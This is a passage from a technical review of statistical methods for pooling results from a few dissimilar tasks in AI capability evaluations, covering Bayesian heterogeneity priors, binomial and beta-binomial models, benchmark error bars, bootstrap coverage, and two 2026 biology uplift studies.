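An evaluator can still ask how different the omitted tasks would have to be to change the decision. If the model were better at those tasks by an average of one unit of log-odds, the chance that a new task is at or above the bar would rise from about a fifth to more than a third. Specialists who know the omitted tasks may be able to judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

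## Prior information and models for counts, 2015 to 2025

All the intervals so far rely on the tested tasks alone for information about τ, and four scores provide very little. A Bayesian analysis can add information from elsewhere. Before looking at the scores, the analyst chooses a prior for τ, a probability distribution describing how large the spread between tasks is likely to be.

Other work from the same years uses raw counts of successes and failures instead of log-odds and standard errors. Counts can be used even when an AI model fails or succeeds at every attempt at a task.

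### Averaging over the spread

Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, use the same two-layer model as before. The mean μ often gets a flat prior, which favours no value over another. The scores then turn the prior for τ into a posterior:

p(τ | scores) ∝ p(τ) × L(τ)

L(τ) measures how well each value of τ fits the scores, and its logarithm is the function that REML maximises. REML keeps only the value of τ at the peak. The Bayesian analysis uses them all:

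p(μ | scores) = ∫ p(μ | τ, scores) p(τ | scores) dτ

For any fixed τ, μ has a normal distribution around the weighted mean, with the usual standard error of 1/√Σwᵢ. The posterior for μ is an average of these normal distributions, weighted by how plausible each value of τ is. A 95% credible interval contains μ with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right.

This avoids estimating τ as exactly zero. The usual estimators put τ at zero for the four nearly identical tasks from earlier. With the narrowest prior in the next table, the posterior median for τ is 0.18 and the interval for the mean is 12% to 27%. That interval is slightly wider than the common-effect interval (13% to 25%) and narrower than the modified Hartung-Knapp interval (11% to 30%).

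AI evaluators have since begun using Bayesian models, for example in the software package HiBayES and in a 2026 laboratory trial, so they now have to choose priors.

### What a half-normal prior assumes

The most common choice for τ is a half-normal prior, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. It makes small values of τ the most likely, and its scale sets how quickly the probability falls as τ increases. The third column below shows what each prior implies for the four-task example, where the mean corresponds to a success rate of 18%.

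| Half-normal scale | 95% of the prior lies below | Range for 95% of tasks | Prior probability that τ exceeds 1.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 7% to 40% | 1.4% |
| 1.0 | 1.96 | 2% to 66% | 22% |
| 2.0 | 3.92 | 0.3% to 95% | 54% |

For comparisons of two treatments on the log-odds scale, Röver and colleagues suggest a scale of 0.5 for the prior on τ. This roughly agrees with a survey of Cochrane reviews, in which the predicted τ had a median of 0.28 and was below 1.16 in 95% of cases. The estimate in the four-task example is 1.23, so the usual medical prior would give a low probability to differences between tasks as large as these.

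Medical comparisons are also a poor guide because they measure the difference between two groups in the same trial, which varies less than the success rates themselves. Röver and colleagues therefore chose a scale of 1.0 when analyzing recovery rates on placebo in four trials of ulcerative colitis. Those trials all treated the same disease, and their recovery rates ranged only from 6% to 15%, whereas capability tests can include tasks as different as a laboratory procedure and a hacking exercise.

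The choice of scale changes the conclusion for the four tasks:

| Half-normal scale | Posterior median of τ | 95% interval for μ | Probability that μ is above the bar | Probability that a new task is above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | (−2.49, −0.51) | 0.3% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 1.15 | (−2.86, −0.14) | 1.8% | 13% |
| 2.0 | 1.43 | (−3.31, 0.31) | 4.3% | 18% |

With either of the first two priors, the evaluator would conclude that the pooled mean is below the bar. With the third, the interval includes the bar, as the Hartung-Knapp interval of (−3.56, 0.56) does.

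Credible intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior, but not for every value of τ. If the true τ were 1.23, the interval from the 0.5 prior would contain the true mean only about 82% of the time, compared with 86% for the normal interval and about 92% for the interval from the 1.0 prior. If the tasks did not differ at all, even the 0.5 prior would give about 99% coverage. So a prior that is too narrow leads to false rule-outs when tasks are very unlike one another.

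A flat prior on τ does not avoid the choice. It can't be used with two tasks, and for the four tasks it gives an interval of about (−4.9, 1.9). Röver and colleagues consider it overly conservative.

### Where a prior for unlike tasks could come from

If true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their log-odds would have a standard deviation of 1.81. Röver and colleagues use this value as a reference point for judging other values of τ. A half-normal prior with scale 1.0 assigns a 7% probability to τ above 1.81, and one with scale 2.0 assigns 37%. An evaluator who deliberately mixes very easy and very hard tasks has reason to prefer the wider prior.

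Specialists can also help estimate τ by judging how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Half of all pairs of tasks differ by more than 0.95τ. Suppose an AI model succeeds half the time on the harder task of a typical pair. It would succeed on the easier one about 72% of the time if τ is 1, and about 87% if τ is 2. People who know the tasks can say which is closer to what they expect, provided they answer before seeing the scores.

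Past evaluations are a third source, much as Cochrane reviews are for medicine, but it is hard to find enough separate sets of tasks. Results from ten earlier AI models on the same four tasks would mostly repeat the same differences in difficulty and would give little evidence of how much other tasks vary.

The scale of the prior matters more than its exact shape. In two examples, Röver and colleagues found that priors with different shapes but the same median gave similar results. A heavier-tailed prior, such as a half-Cauchy distribution, gives more probability to unexpectedly large values of τ.

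Scales of 1.0 and 2.0 are both defensible for the four tasks, so a report should show the results under each to let readers see that the rule-out depends on the prior. However, Röver and colleagues warn that running many alternative analyses can produce conflicting conclusions, and recommend specifying analyses in advance. Before testing, an evaluator could name a main prior and a wider alternative, and state what it will do if the two lead to different conclusions.

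### When an AI model fails every attempt

Suppose the evaluator makes only 20 attempts at each of the four tasks, and the AI model succeeds 0, 2, 5 and 10 times. The standard error of a log-odds from x successes in n attempts is √(1/x + 1/(n − x)), so for task A, with 0 successes, both the log-odds and its standard error are infinite. Raw percentages also fail for task A, because its estimated standard error is zero. As Nyaga and Arbyn (2024) explain in *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*, a standard error of zero leaves the weight undefined, and the analysis excludes the task.

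The traditional remedy is a continuity correction, which adds a small number to both the successes and the failures. The table shows results with the correction applied to task A only and the tasks pooled with the Paule-Mandel estimator.

| Treatment of task A | Log-odds used for A | Weight of A | Pooled success rate | Upper end of Hartung-Knapp interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | none | 0% | 27% | 84% |
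| Add 0.1 | −5.3 | 5% | 23% | 74% |
| Add 0.5 | −3.7 | 15% | 19% | 71% |
| Add 1 | −3.0 | 19% | 20% | 66% |

A smaller correction gives task A a more extreme score but also a larger standard error, so the task gets less weight. The data provide no basis for choosing one correction over another, though 0.5 is the convention.

Leaving out the failed task overstates the AI model's ability here. It would be more dangerous to leave out a task on which the model got full marks, because that would lower the average and could produce a false rule-out.

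### Models for counts

A binomial mixed model needs no correction. It replaces the first layer of the random-effects model with the probability of the observed count:

xᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) ~ N(μ, τ²)

The probability of no successes in 20 attempts is (1 − p)²⁰, which is finite for any p. Task A's result can therefore count as evidence that its success rate is low, without the analyst having to invent a score for it. The second layer is the same as before. The likelihood involves an integral over pᵢ with no simple formula, so a computer has to evaluate it numerically.

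For the counts 0, 2, 5 and 10, maximum likelihood gives a μ of about −1.75 and a τ of about 1.3. Converting μ back to a success rate gives 15%, which is the rate on the median task. The average success rate is about 21%, because the few tasks on which the AI model does well raise it. Nyaga and Arbyn stress the difference between these two rates, which grows with τ. An evaluator who sets a bar for the average success rate should not compare that bar with the 15%.

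The beta-binomial model describes the success rates directly, with a beta distribution between 0 and 1:

pᵢ ~ Beta(a, b)

mean = a/(a + b)

ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, and it increases with the differences between tasks. For the four counts, maximum likelihood gives a = 0.81 and b = 3.13. The mean success rate is 21%, ρ is 0.20, and the standard deviation between tasks is 18 percentage points. With these values, about one task in five would have no successes in 20 attempts, so task A's result is unremarkable.

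The model also gives an estimate for each task, (xᵢ + a)/(nᵢ + a + b), which is 3% instead of 0% for task A and 45% instead of 50% for task D. This is a form of partial pooling, which draws each task's estimate towards the mean.

These models can be difficult to fit to a few tasks. Nyaga and Arbyn ran 2,000 simulations per setting with 3 to 30 studies. When three or five studies did not truly differ, the binomial mixed model could be fitted almost every time, but the beta-binomial model only about half the time. When studies did differ, these two models estimated the average success rate best. Even so, all the methods had coverage below 95% with five studies.

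*Meta-analysis of incidence rate data in the presence of zero events* (2015) reports a similar result for event rates. With 5 and 10 studies, the standard weighted average had poor coverage with or without a continuity correction. Coverage was slightly below 95% for a random-effects model for the counts and slightly above 95% for its Bayesian versions.

Some capability tests compare people who have access to an AI model with people who don't, as a clinical trial compares two treatments. *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches* (Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues, 2022) simulated sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 such trials, with 10,000 data sets for each number. When the treatment had no average effect, the standard beta-binomial interval and the Hartung-Knapp interval both had coverage of at least 95%. The beta-binomial interval was shorter, with a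 median length on the log-odds scale of 1.9 against 2.8 for four trials, and 4.4 against 14.2 for two.

That advantage may not hold for tasks that are very different from one another. Felsch and colleagues drew the spread between trials from past medical reviews, which gave a median τ of about 0.5. Their standard beta-binomial model also assumes the same treatment effect in every trial. With two trials, no method that kept adequate coverage detected a real effect more than 5% of the time.

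### Bayesian and adjusted intervals compared

Seide, Röver and Friede (2019), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, compared Bayesian intervals with most of the alternatives, including normal, Hartung-Knapp and modified Hartung-Knapp intervals and several models for counts. The Bayesian intervals used half-normal priors of scale 0.5 and 1.0. They simulated 2, 3, 5 or 10 trials with 25 to 1,000 patients per group and an I² between 0 and 90%. The trials were equal in size, or one was ten times as large or a tenth as large as the others. They ran each combination 2,000 times.

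When trials differed, the unadjusted intervals mostly had coverage below 95%, especially when the trials were unequal in size. The Hartung-Knapp adjustments raised coverage but sometimes made the intervals too wide to be useful. The Bayesian intervals generally had better coverage than the unadjusted ones and were considerably narrower than the adjusted ones, with some exceptions. Seide and colleagues call them a promising compromise.

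The Bayesian intervals did worse when τ was very large. In some extreme scenarios, coverage fell as low as 40% for both Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. Seide and colleagues consider a τ between 1 and 2 unrealistically large for clinical trials, so these failures worry them less. But the four-task example has a τ of 1.23, which is in the range where the compromise is least reliable.

The more complex models for counts brought little improvement, and one of them failed to reach a solution in 18% of the simulations.

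### Two newer intervals without a prior

In *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies*, Duan, Mathew and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to allow for the uncertainty in τ without a prior. The first, a fiducial interval, simulates values of τ much as the newer prediction intervals do. Each round draws a random number from a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and solves the Paule-Mandel equation with that number in place of k − 1, setting τ to zero if there is no solution. It then draws a mean from the normal distribution for that τ. The interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of these means.

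For the four original tasks, the fiducial interval is the same as the Hartung-Knapp interval, (−3.56, 0.56). The two methods differ when scores agree closely, as they do for the four nearly identical tasks. There, almost every draw gives a τ of zero, so the fiducial interval is practically the common-effect interval, (−1.89, −1.11). This avoids the implausibly short Hartung-Knapp interval but offers less protection than the modified Hartung-Knapp interval if real differences between tasks have gone undetected.

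The second approach starts from a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with μ free and with μ fixed at a chosen value, such as the bar. The test statistic, the signed square root of twice the difference in log-likelihood, is roughly standard normal when there are many studies, but four tasks are too few for that approximation. If it held, the test would rule out a mean at the bar, because the statistic there is 2.02 in absolute value, just beyond the usual limit of 1.96.

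Duan and colleagues tried rescaling the statistic by its simulated mean and standard deviation, and also tried taking the p-value directly from simulated data. For the four tasks, the second method gives a p-value of about 0.10 instead of 0.04, so the rule-out no longer holds.

They tested these intervals on simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 10 trials, with 5,000 simulations per setting. The trials were equal in size, equal except for one larger or smaller trial, or half large and half small. With equal sizes, Hartung-Knapp already worked well. With unequal sizes and few trials, the fiducial interval kept its coverage closest to 95%. Its median length was greater than that of the existing intervals, but its length varied less. The interval from simulated p-values had more accurate coverage than modified Hartung-Knapp and was shorter when trials were few. Duan and colleagues found that none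 of the methods gave useful information with two trials.

These results favour the newer intervals when tasks have very different numbers of runs, but the evidence so far comes from the team that proposed those intervals.

### Whether the prior determines the conclusion

The main objection to Bayesian methods with four tasks is that the prior can determine the conclusion. In medicine, Duan and colleagues reanalysed two trials of the transplant drug belatacept and found a statistically significant pooled effect with a half-normal prior of scale 0.5 but not with one of scale 1.0. In several examples from Röver and colleagues, the posterior for τ looked much like the prior, so the data had added little. A developer that wanted to avoid stronger safeguards could choose a narrow prior and obtain a rule-out.

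Defenders of priors reply that other methods also make assumptions about τ but leave them unstated. A common-effect analysis sets τ to zero, and the normal interval treats the estimate of τ as exact. A prior at least states the assumption openly, so critics can challenge it. Röver and colleagues add that the prior is usually not the most influential of the assumptions, which also include normality, exchangeability and the selection of studies.

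The reply works well against those two methods but less well against the Hartung-Knapp interval, which does not depend on an estimate of τ when tasks are equally precise. For the four tasks, the Hartung-Knapp interval matches a Bayesian interval from a prior that is flat on the logarithm of the total variance, τ² + s². With that prior, the posterior probability that τ is above 3 is still 9%. An evaluator with good reason to think such a large spread impossible can justify a shorter interval. Without such a reason, a rule-out obtained with a half-normal prior but not with Hartung-Knapp comes from the prior rather than the tests.

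## Statistical models reach AI evaluation, 2024 to 2026

For years, AI developers mostly published test results as percentages with no estimate of uncertainty. Starting in 2024, researchers at AI companies, universities and government institutes proposed ways to estimate it. They drew more on social science and Bayesian textbooks than on medical meta-analysis.

The proposals differ in what they treat as random. A score could have been different if the model had answered differently on another attempt, the test had contained other questions, or the evaluator had chosen other tasks. With four unlike tasks, the choice of tasks is by far the largest source of uncertainty, and several of the new methods leave it out.

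### Error bars for large benchmarks

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) asked developers to report a standard error beside every score. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The standard error of the average score is then √(Var(s)/n) for n questions, and Miller's 95% interval is the same normal interval, with questions in place of tasks.

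If the AI model answers each question K times, the variance of the average score has two parts:

Var(μ̂) = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K)/n

Var(x) is the variation in true performance between questions, and σᵢ² is the variation between repeated answers to question i. In Miller's example, true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σᵢ² is 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Rerunning the same four tasks is limited in the same way.

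Questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add up the errors within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √(Σ over clusters of (Σ over questions in the cluster of (s − s̄))²)

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, correcting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model.

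An evaluator could use the same formula for a few unlike tasks by treating each task as a cluster. In the earlier example of 20 attempts at each of four tasks, with 0, 2, 5 and 10 successes, the average success rate is 21%. Treating the 80 attempts as independent gives an interval of 12% to 30%, and clustering by task widens it to between 3% and 40%. That is a big improvement, but the interval is still too narrow. The formula underestimates the variance because it divides by the number of clusters instead of one less, and its multiplier of 1.96 is too small for four clusters. Correcting both raises the upper end to 56%, above the 50% bar.

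Neither correction matters with 588 passages, and Miller had large tests in mind. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time, so new tests should have at least 1,000. Miller also gives each benchmark its own error bar and doesn't combine benchmarks, so the method accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of tests.

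### When the test set is small

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that such formulas fail on the small, specialised tests that evaluators increasingly use. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal interval when there are many questions. If an AI model fails all 20 questions in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior would run from 0.1% to 16%.

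They used simulation to measure how often each interval contained the true success rate, with tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 data sets from each rate. Even with 100 independent questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also too narrow. The Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, did well.

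The simulations with clustered questions are closer to the problem of unlike tasks. Each cluster t had its own success rate:

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Here θ is the overall success rate and d controls how alike the clusters are; a small d makes them very different. The normal, clustered and bootstrap intervals had too little coverage on small tests. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every test size.

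The simulations favoured the Bayesian model, because Bowyer and colleagues drew d from the same distribution that the model used as its prior for d. The Bayesian interval still did well when they tried other distributions for θ, but they did not vary the distribution of d. The value of d determines the spread between tasks, which an evaluator with four tasks knows least about. They also don't state how many clusters each simulated test had, though a test of three questions can't have had more than three.

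Their prior for d is at least cautious. The correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(d + 1), and the prior gives a 98% probability that it exceeds 0.2, roughly the value estimated from the four counts above. So the model assumes that tasks are very unlike one another unless the data show otherwise.

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered questions, but medical statisticians had several. One is the Hartung-Knapp interval, which an evaluator can apply to the log-odds of each cluster. Bowyer and colleagues raise a fair objection to intervals of this type. When they used the t distribution to compare two models on a few questions, coverage improved, but some intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide, which they call "clearly not useful". An interval calculated on the log-odds scale and converted back to percentages can't be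 that wide, but with two or three tasks it can come close.

### HiBayES and its priors

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released a package for multilevel Bayesian analysis. The institute's *HiBayES* announcement gives cost as one motive, since a single complex task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and recommends it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

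The package can represent attempts within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains. For one AI model tested in several domains, the statistical model is essentially the binomial mixed model for counts, with domains in place of tasks. The spread between domains, σ, corresponds to τ, so the method treats the choice of domains as a source of uncertainty. The prior on σ is half-normal with scale 0.1.

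In the first worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains, which makes more sense if both matter equally.

Luettgau and colleagues also report that conventional standard errors were much narrower than the 95% intervals from HiBayES, and warn that this could cause overconfidence. However, a conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Calculated that way, the conventional intervals are 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as the HiBayES intervals of 44% to 49% and 83% to 85%. With thousands of questions, the two approaches give nearly the same interval for each domain.

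The estimated spread between domains, σ, can depend heavily on the prior. A half-normal prior with scale 0.1 gives a 95% probability that σ is below 0.2. But the two domains are 1.78 apart in log-odds, which on its own suggests a σ of about 1.26. Combining this gap with the prior gives a σ of only about 0.35. The data contain more than 8,000 answers, which determine the two success rates very precisely but provide only one gap from which to estimate σ.

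This prior would severely affect a rule-out based on the four original tasks. Combined with a flat prior for the mean, it gives a posterior median of about 0.2 for τ and an interval of 12% to 26% for the pooled mean. That interval is almost the same as the common-effect interval (13% to 25%) and far shorter than the Hartung-Knapp interval (3% to 64%).

This criticism applies to one illustrative prior, which users can change. Luettgau and colleagues use wider priors elsewhere in the paper and recommend checking what a prior implies before looking at the results. But evaluators often copy worked examples. Near a success rate of 50%, a σ of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01 between attempts at the same task. Bowyer and colleagues' prior gives almost no probability to a value that low, so the two groups, writing in the same year, made nearly opposite assumptions about how much tasks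 differ.

Luettgau and colleagues describe their example from GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, as low in data. They ran four AI models at several levels of reasoning effort, with ten attempts per task, and collected 11,650 results. The models usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, and a beta-binomial model fitted this pattern better than a binomial model. This two-peaked pattern is evidence that a normal distribution can describe performance across tasks poorly. But the data were scarce only in attempts per task, and with 165 tasks, the spread between tasks is easy to estimate.

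All three worked examples use real benchmark results, for which nobody knows the true values, so they can't show how often the intervals contain those values. Luettgau and colleagues rely on textbooks for their general claims about small samples.

### Two meanings of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the test.

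Rice and colleagues drew much the same distinction for clinical trials. In the four-task example, the standard error was 0.2 for one quantity and 0.65 for the other, so readers can't judge the error bar on an average unless the report says which quantity it estimates.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. They were valid for generalized accuracy, but repeating each question made them shorter.

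The third method they compared is a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the chance that AI model j answers question i correctly is

ln(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ + bᵢ, with bᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

where aⱼ is the AI model's ability and bᵢ is how easy the question is. This gave the shortest intervals for generalized accuracy, at the price of more assumptions. NIST reports that the mixed model agrees with the simpler estimates when it is well specified.

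The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are valid. They were more consistent when repeating a question on the table task than on the argument task, but their performance varied more between questions. Adding new questions would therefore make the measurement of performance on the table task more precise than repeating existing ones would.

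On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels assigned by the specialists who wrote the questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. Evaluators should therefore check specialists' judgements of difficulty against past results before using them to set a prior for τ or to adjust for known differences between tasks.

Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. An evaluator can't tell from a precise figure for GPQA-Diamond how the same model would do on a laboratory procedure. To estimate that, the evaluator would have to treat whole tests as the random draws, and the sample size would then be only the number of tests.

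### Resampling questions and resampling tasks

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the collected data with replacement. Evaluators like it because it works for almost any summary score without a special formula. The meaning of the resulting interval depends on what they resample.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, study scores that average over several tasks. They resample the questions within each task, recompute each task's accuracy, and average over the same tasks every time. The resulting interval therefore applies only to those tasks. For the original four tasks, it would run from about 17% to 30% around the raw average success rate of 23%, no matter how different the tasks were from one another.

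They also propose a Bayesian beta-binomial model as an alternative, and illustrate its advantage with two AI models on three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B is truly better, by 2.5 points on the smallest task. The bootstrap interval for the difference between the averages includes zero, but the Bayesian interval correctly excludes it.

That conclusion, however, came from the prior rather than the data. The prior was centred on 50% for model A and 52.5% for model B, and had as much weight as about 4,000 imaginary questions on each task. If both priors had been centred on 50%, the Bayesian interval for A minus B would have been about −1.0 to 0.7 percentage points, which includes zero.

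An evaluator has to resample the tasks themselves to account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. METR did this for the time horizons it introduced in 2025. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR resampled families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It had well over a hundred tasks in dozens of families, which is enough for this bootstrap to work reasonably well.

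With a handful of tasks it does not. Suppose an evaluator resamples k scores and takes their unweighted mean. Each draw picks one of the k scores at random, so it has variance Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/k. The mean of k independent draws has variance

Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/k² = ((k − 1)/k) × S²/k

where S² is the usual sample variance, with k − 1 in the denominator. On average, S²/k equals the true variance of the mean. The bootstrap variance is therefore too small by a factor of (k − 1)/k on average, which is a quarter too small with four tasks and half too small with two. Miller's clustered standard error has the same fault when all the clusters are the same size.

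Resampling the attempts as well adds about s²/k to the variance. The average ratio of the bootstrap variance to the true variance is then

(k − 1)/k + s²/(τ² + s²)

For the four original tasks, this ratio is about 0.85. The scores already contain the noise, so the extra term counts it a second time, which happens to offset part of the shortfall. As the number of attempts grows, the extra term disappears and the ratio falls back to 0.75.

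The interval is also flawed because it ignores the uncertainty in S. The table shows the interval's coverage when the evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 bootstrap standard errors. These figures apply when the scores are normally distributed and equally precise, and the spread between tasks is much larger than the noise.

| Number of tasks (k) | Bootstrap variance relative to the true variance | Coverage with bootstrap standard error | Coverage of the normal interval |
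|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 81% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 86% |
| 5 | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 92% |

Many evaluators use the percentile interval instead, which runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of the resampled means. With two or three tasks, it runs from the lowest score to the highest, because resamples containing only the lowest-scoring task, or only the highest-scoring one, each occur more than 2.5% of the time. The interval then misses the true mean whenever all the task scores fall on the same side of it, so its coverage is 50% with two tasks and 75% with three. With four tasks, coverage is about 80%.

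The four tasks in the original example can be resampled in 256 ways, and the percentile interval runs from −2.5 to −0.45 on the log-odds scale, or from 8% to 39%. It is half as wide as the Hartung-Knapp interval on the log-odds scale, and it supports a rule-out that the Hartung-Knapp interval does not. If the true mean were exactly at the bar, a percentile interval from four tasks would lie entirely below the bar about 10% of the time.

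Multiplying the bootstrap standard error by √(k/(k − 1)) and using the t distribution fixes both faults. But when the tasks are equally precise, the result is the Hartung-Knapp interval, which can be computed without resampling.

### Few attempts at each task

Someone who misuses an AI model can often try again after a failure, so the chance of at least one success in many attempts may matter more than the average success rate. Evaluators call this chance Pass@k, where k is the number of attempts at a task. Measuring it directly takes at least k attempts.

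In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) estimate Pass@k from fewer attempts. They assume that success rates vary across tasks according to a mixture of one to four beta distributions. They fit the mixture to the observed counts, then use it to calculate both Pass@k and the chance that every attempt succeeds.

The single beta distribution fitted earlier to the counts 0, 2, 5 and 10 shows why the spread between tasks matters. Its average success rate is 21%. If every task had exactly that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 90%. With the fitted spread it is 69%, because the model almost never succeeds on some tasks, even with repeated attempts. With the same spread, the chance that all ten attempts succeed is about 0.2%.

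Tironi and colleagues checked their estimates on 104 combinations of AI model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per task. They used five attempts per task to estimate results for 60 attempts, then compared the estimates with the full data. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for a method that treated each observed success rate as exact. On sets of 30 mathematics tasks, the errors were 4.8 and 12.9 points. They recommend the direct estimate whenever there are enough attempts for it.

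The method treats tasks as random draws, so its intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. They use the multiplier 1.96 and an approximation that relies on having many tasks. The published check used 30 problems from a mathematics competition with five attempts at each, and the intervals for all 20 AI models contained the 80-attempt result on every measure. But that result came from the same 30 problems, so an interval that allows for the choice of problems should almost always contain it. Testing coverage would require comparing the intervals with results on new problems.

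In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict an AI model's success rate on a new benchmark from at most 31 results. They used millions of public test results to choose a starting estimate, gave it the weight of two observations and updated it as results came in. Across 79 pairs of AI model and benchmark, this starting estimate did no better on average than starting at 50%. This is a warning for evaluators who hope to use past tests to predict results on a new one. Ergun and colleagues did not test the coverage of their intervals.

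### Which methods have faced fewer than ten unlike tasks

| Method | What it treats as randomly drawn | Evidence on coverage with fewer than ten unlike tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's clustered standard error | Clusters of questions | Too low: about 81% with four equal clusters |
| Bowyer and colleagues' clustered Bayesian model | Clusters of questions | Good on very small tests, if the prior for the spread is right |
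| HiBayES | Domains, subdomains and questions | None in its worked examples |
| NIST's mixed model | Questions | No coverage figures in NIST's summary |
| Longjohn and colleagues' bootstrap | Questions within fixed tasks | Does not apply to new tasks |
| Bootstrap over tasks | Tasks | Too low: about 80% with four tasks |
| Beta mixtures | Tasks | None; checked on 30 tasks or more |

The figures for the clustered standard error and the bootstrap over tasks come from theory and assume normally distributed scores. Simulations by Nyaga and Arbyn and by Seide and colleagues offer indirect evidence about HiBayES and NIST's mixed model, because they tested models of the same family on small sets of medical studies. Neither team simulated anything like a laboratory procedure combined with a hacking exercise.

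Before an evaluation, evaluators can simulate their own design with the planned number of tasks and attempts and several plausible values of τ, then count how often the chosen interval contains the true mean. The slowest Bayesian model that Bowyer and colleagues timed took 200 milliseconds per data set, so 5,000 simulated evaluations would take about 17 minutes.

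## Two biology studies of 2026 that pooled unlike tasks

In February 2026, two research teams published experiments on how much AI models help novices with biology. Each team combined results from very different tasks into one number. In Active Site's laboratory trial, people with AI were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as people with only the internet. The headline result of the Scale AI and SecureBio study, which used exam questions and computer-based problems, was that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate.

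Part of the gap between 1.42 and 4.16 is real, because laboratory work differs from exam questions. But the two numbers are also different statistics, and how each team pooled its tasks affects what its number means.

### The Active Site trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The staff who graded the results did not know who had used AI.

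The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing a core workflow of three of the five tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The risk ratio in the table is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
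| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

Only nine people completed the workflow, four with AI and five without. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Because success was so rare, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The main result therefore can't distinguish between no effect and a moderate one.

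Hong and colleagues responded by using more of the information within each task, recording how many steps each participant completed. On that measure, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. They also pooled the five tasks, which they decided to do only after seeing how few people had succeeded.

### Choosing among four Bayesian models

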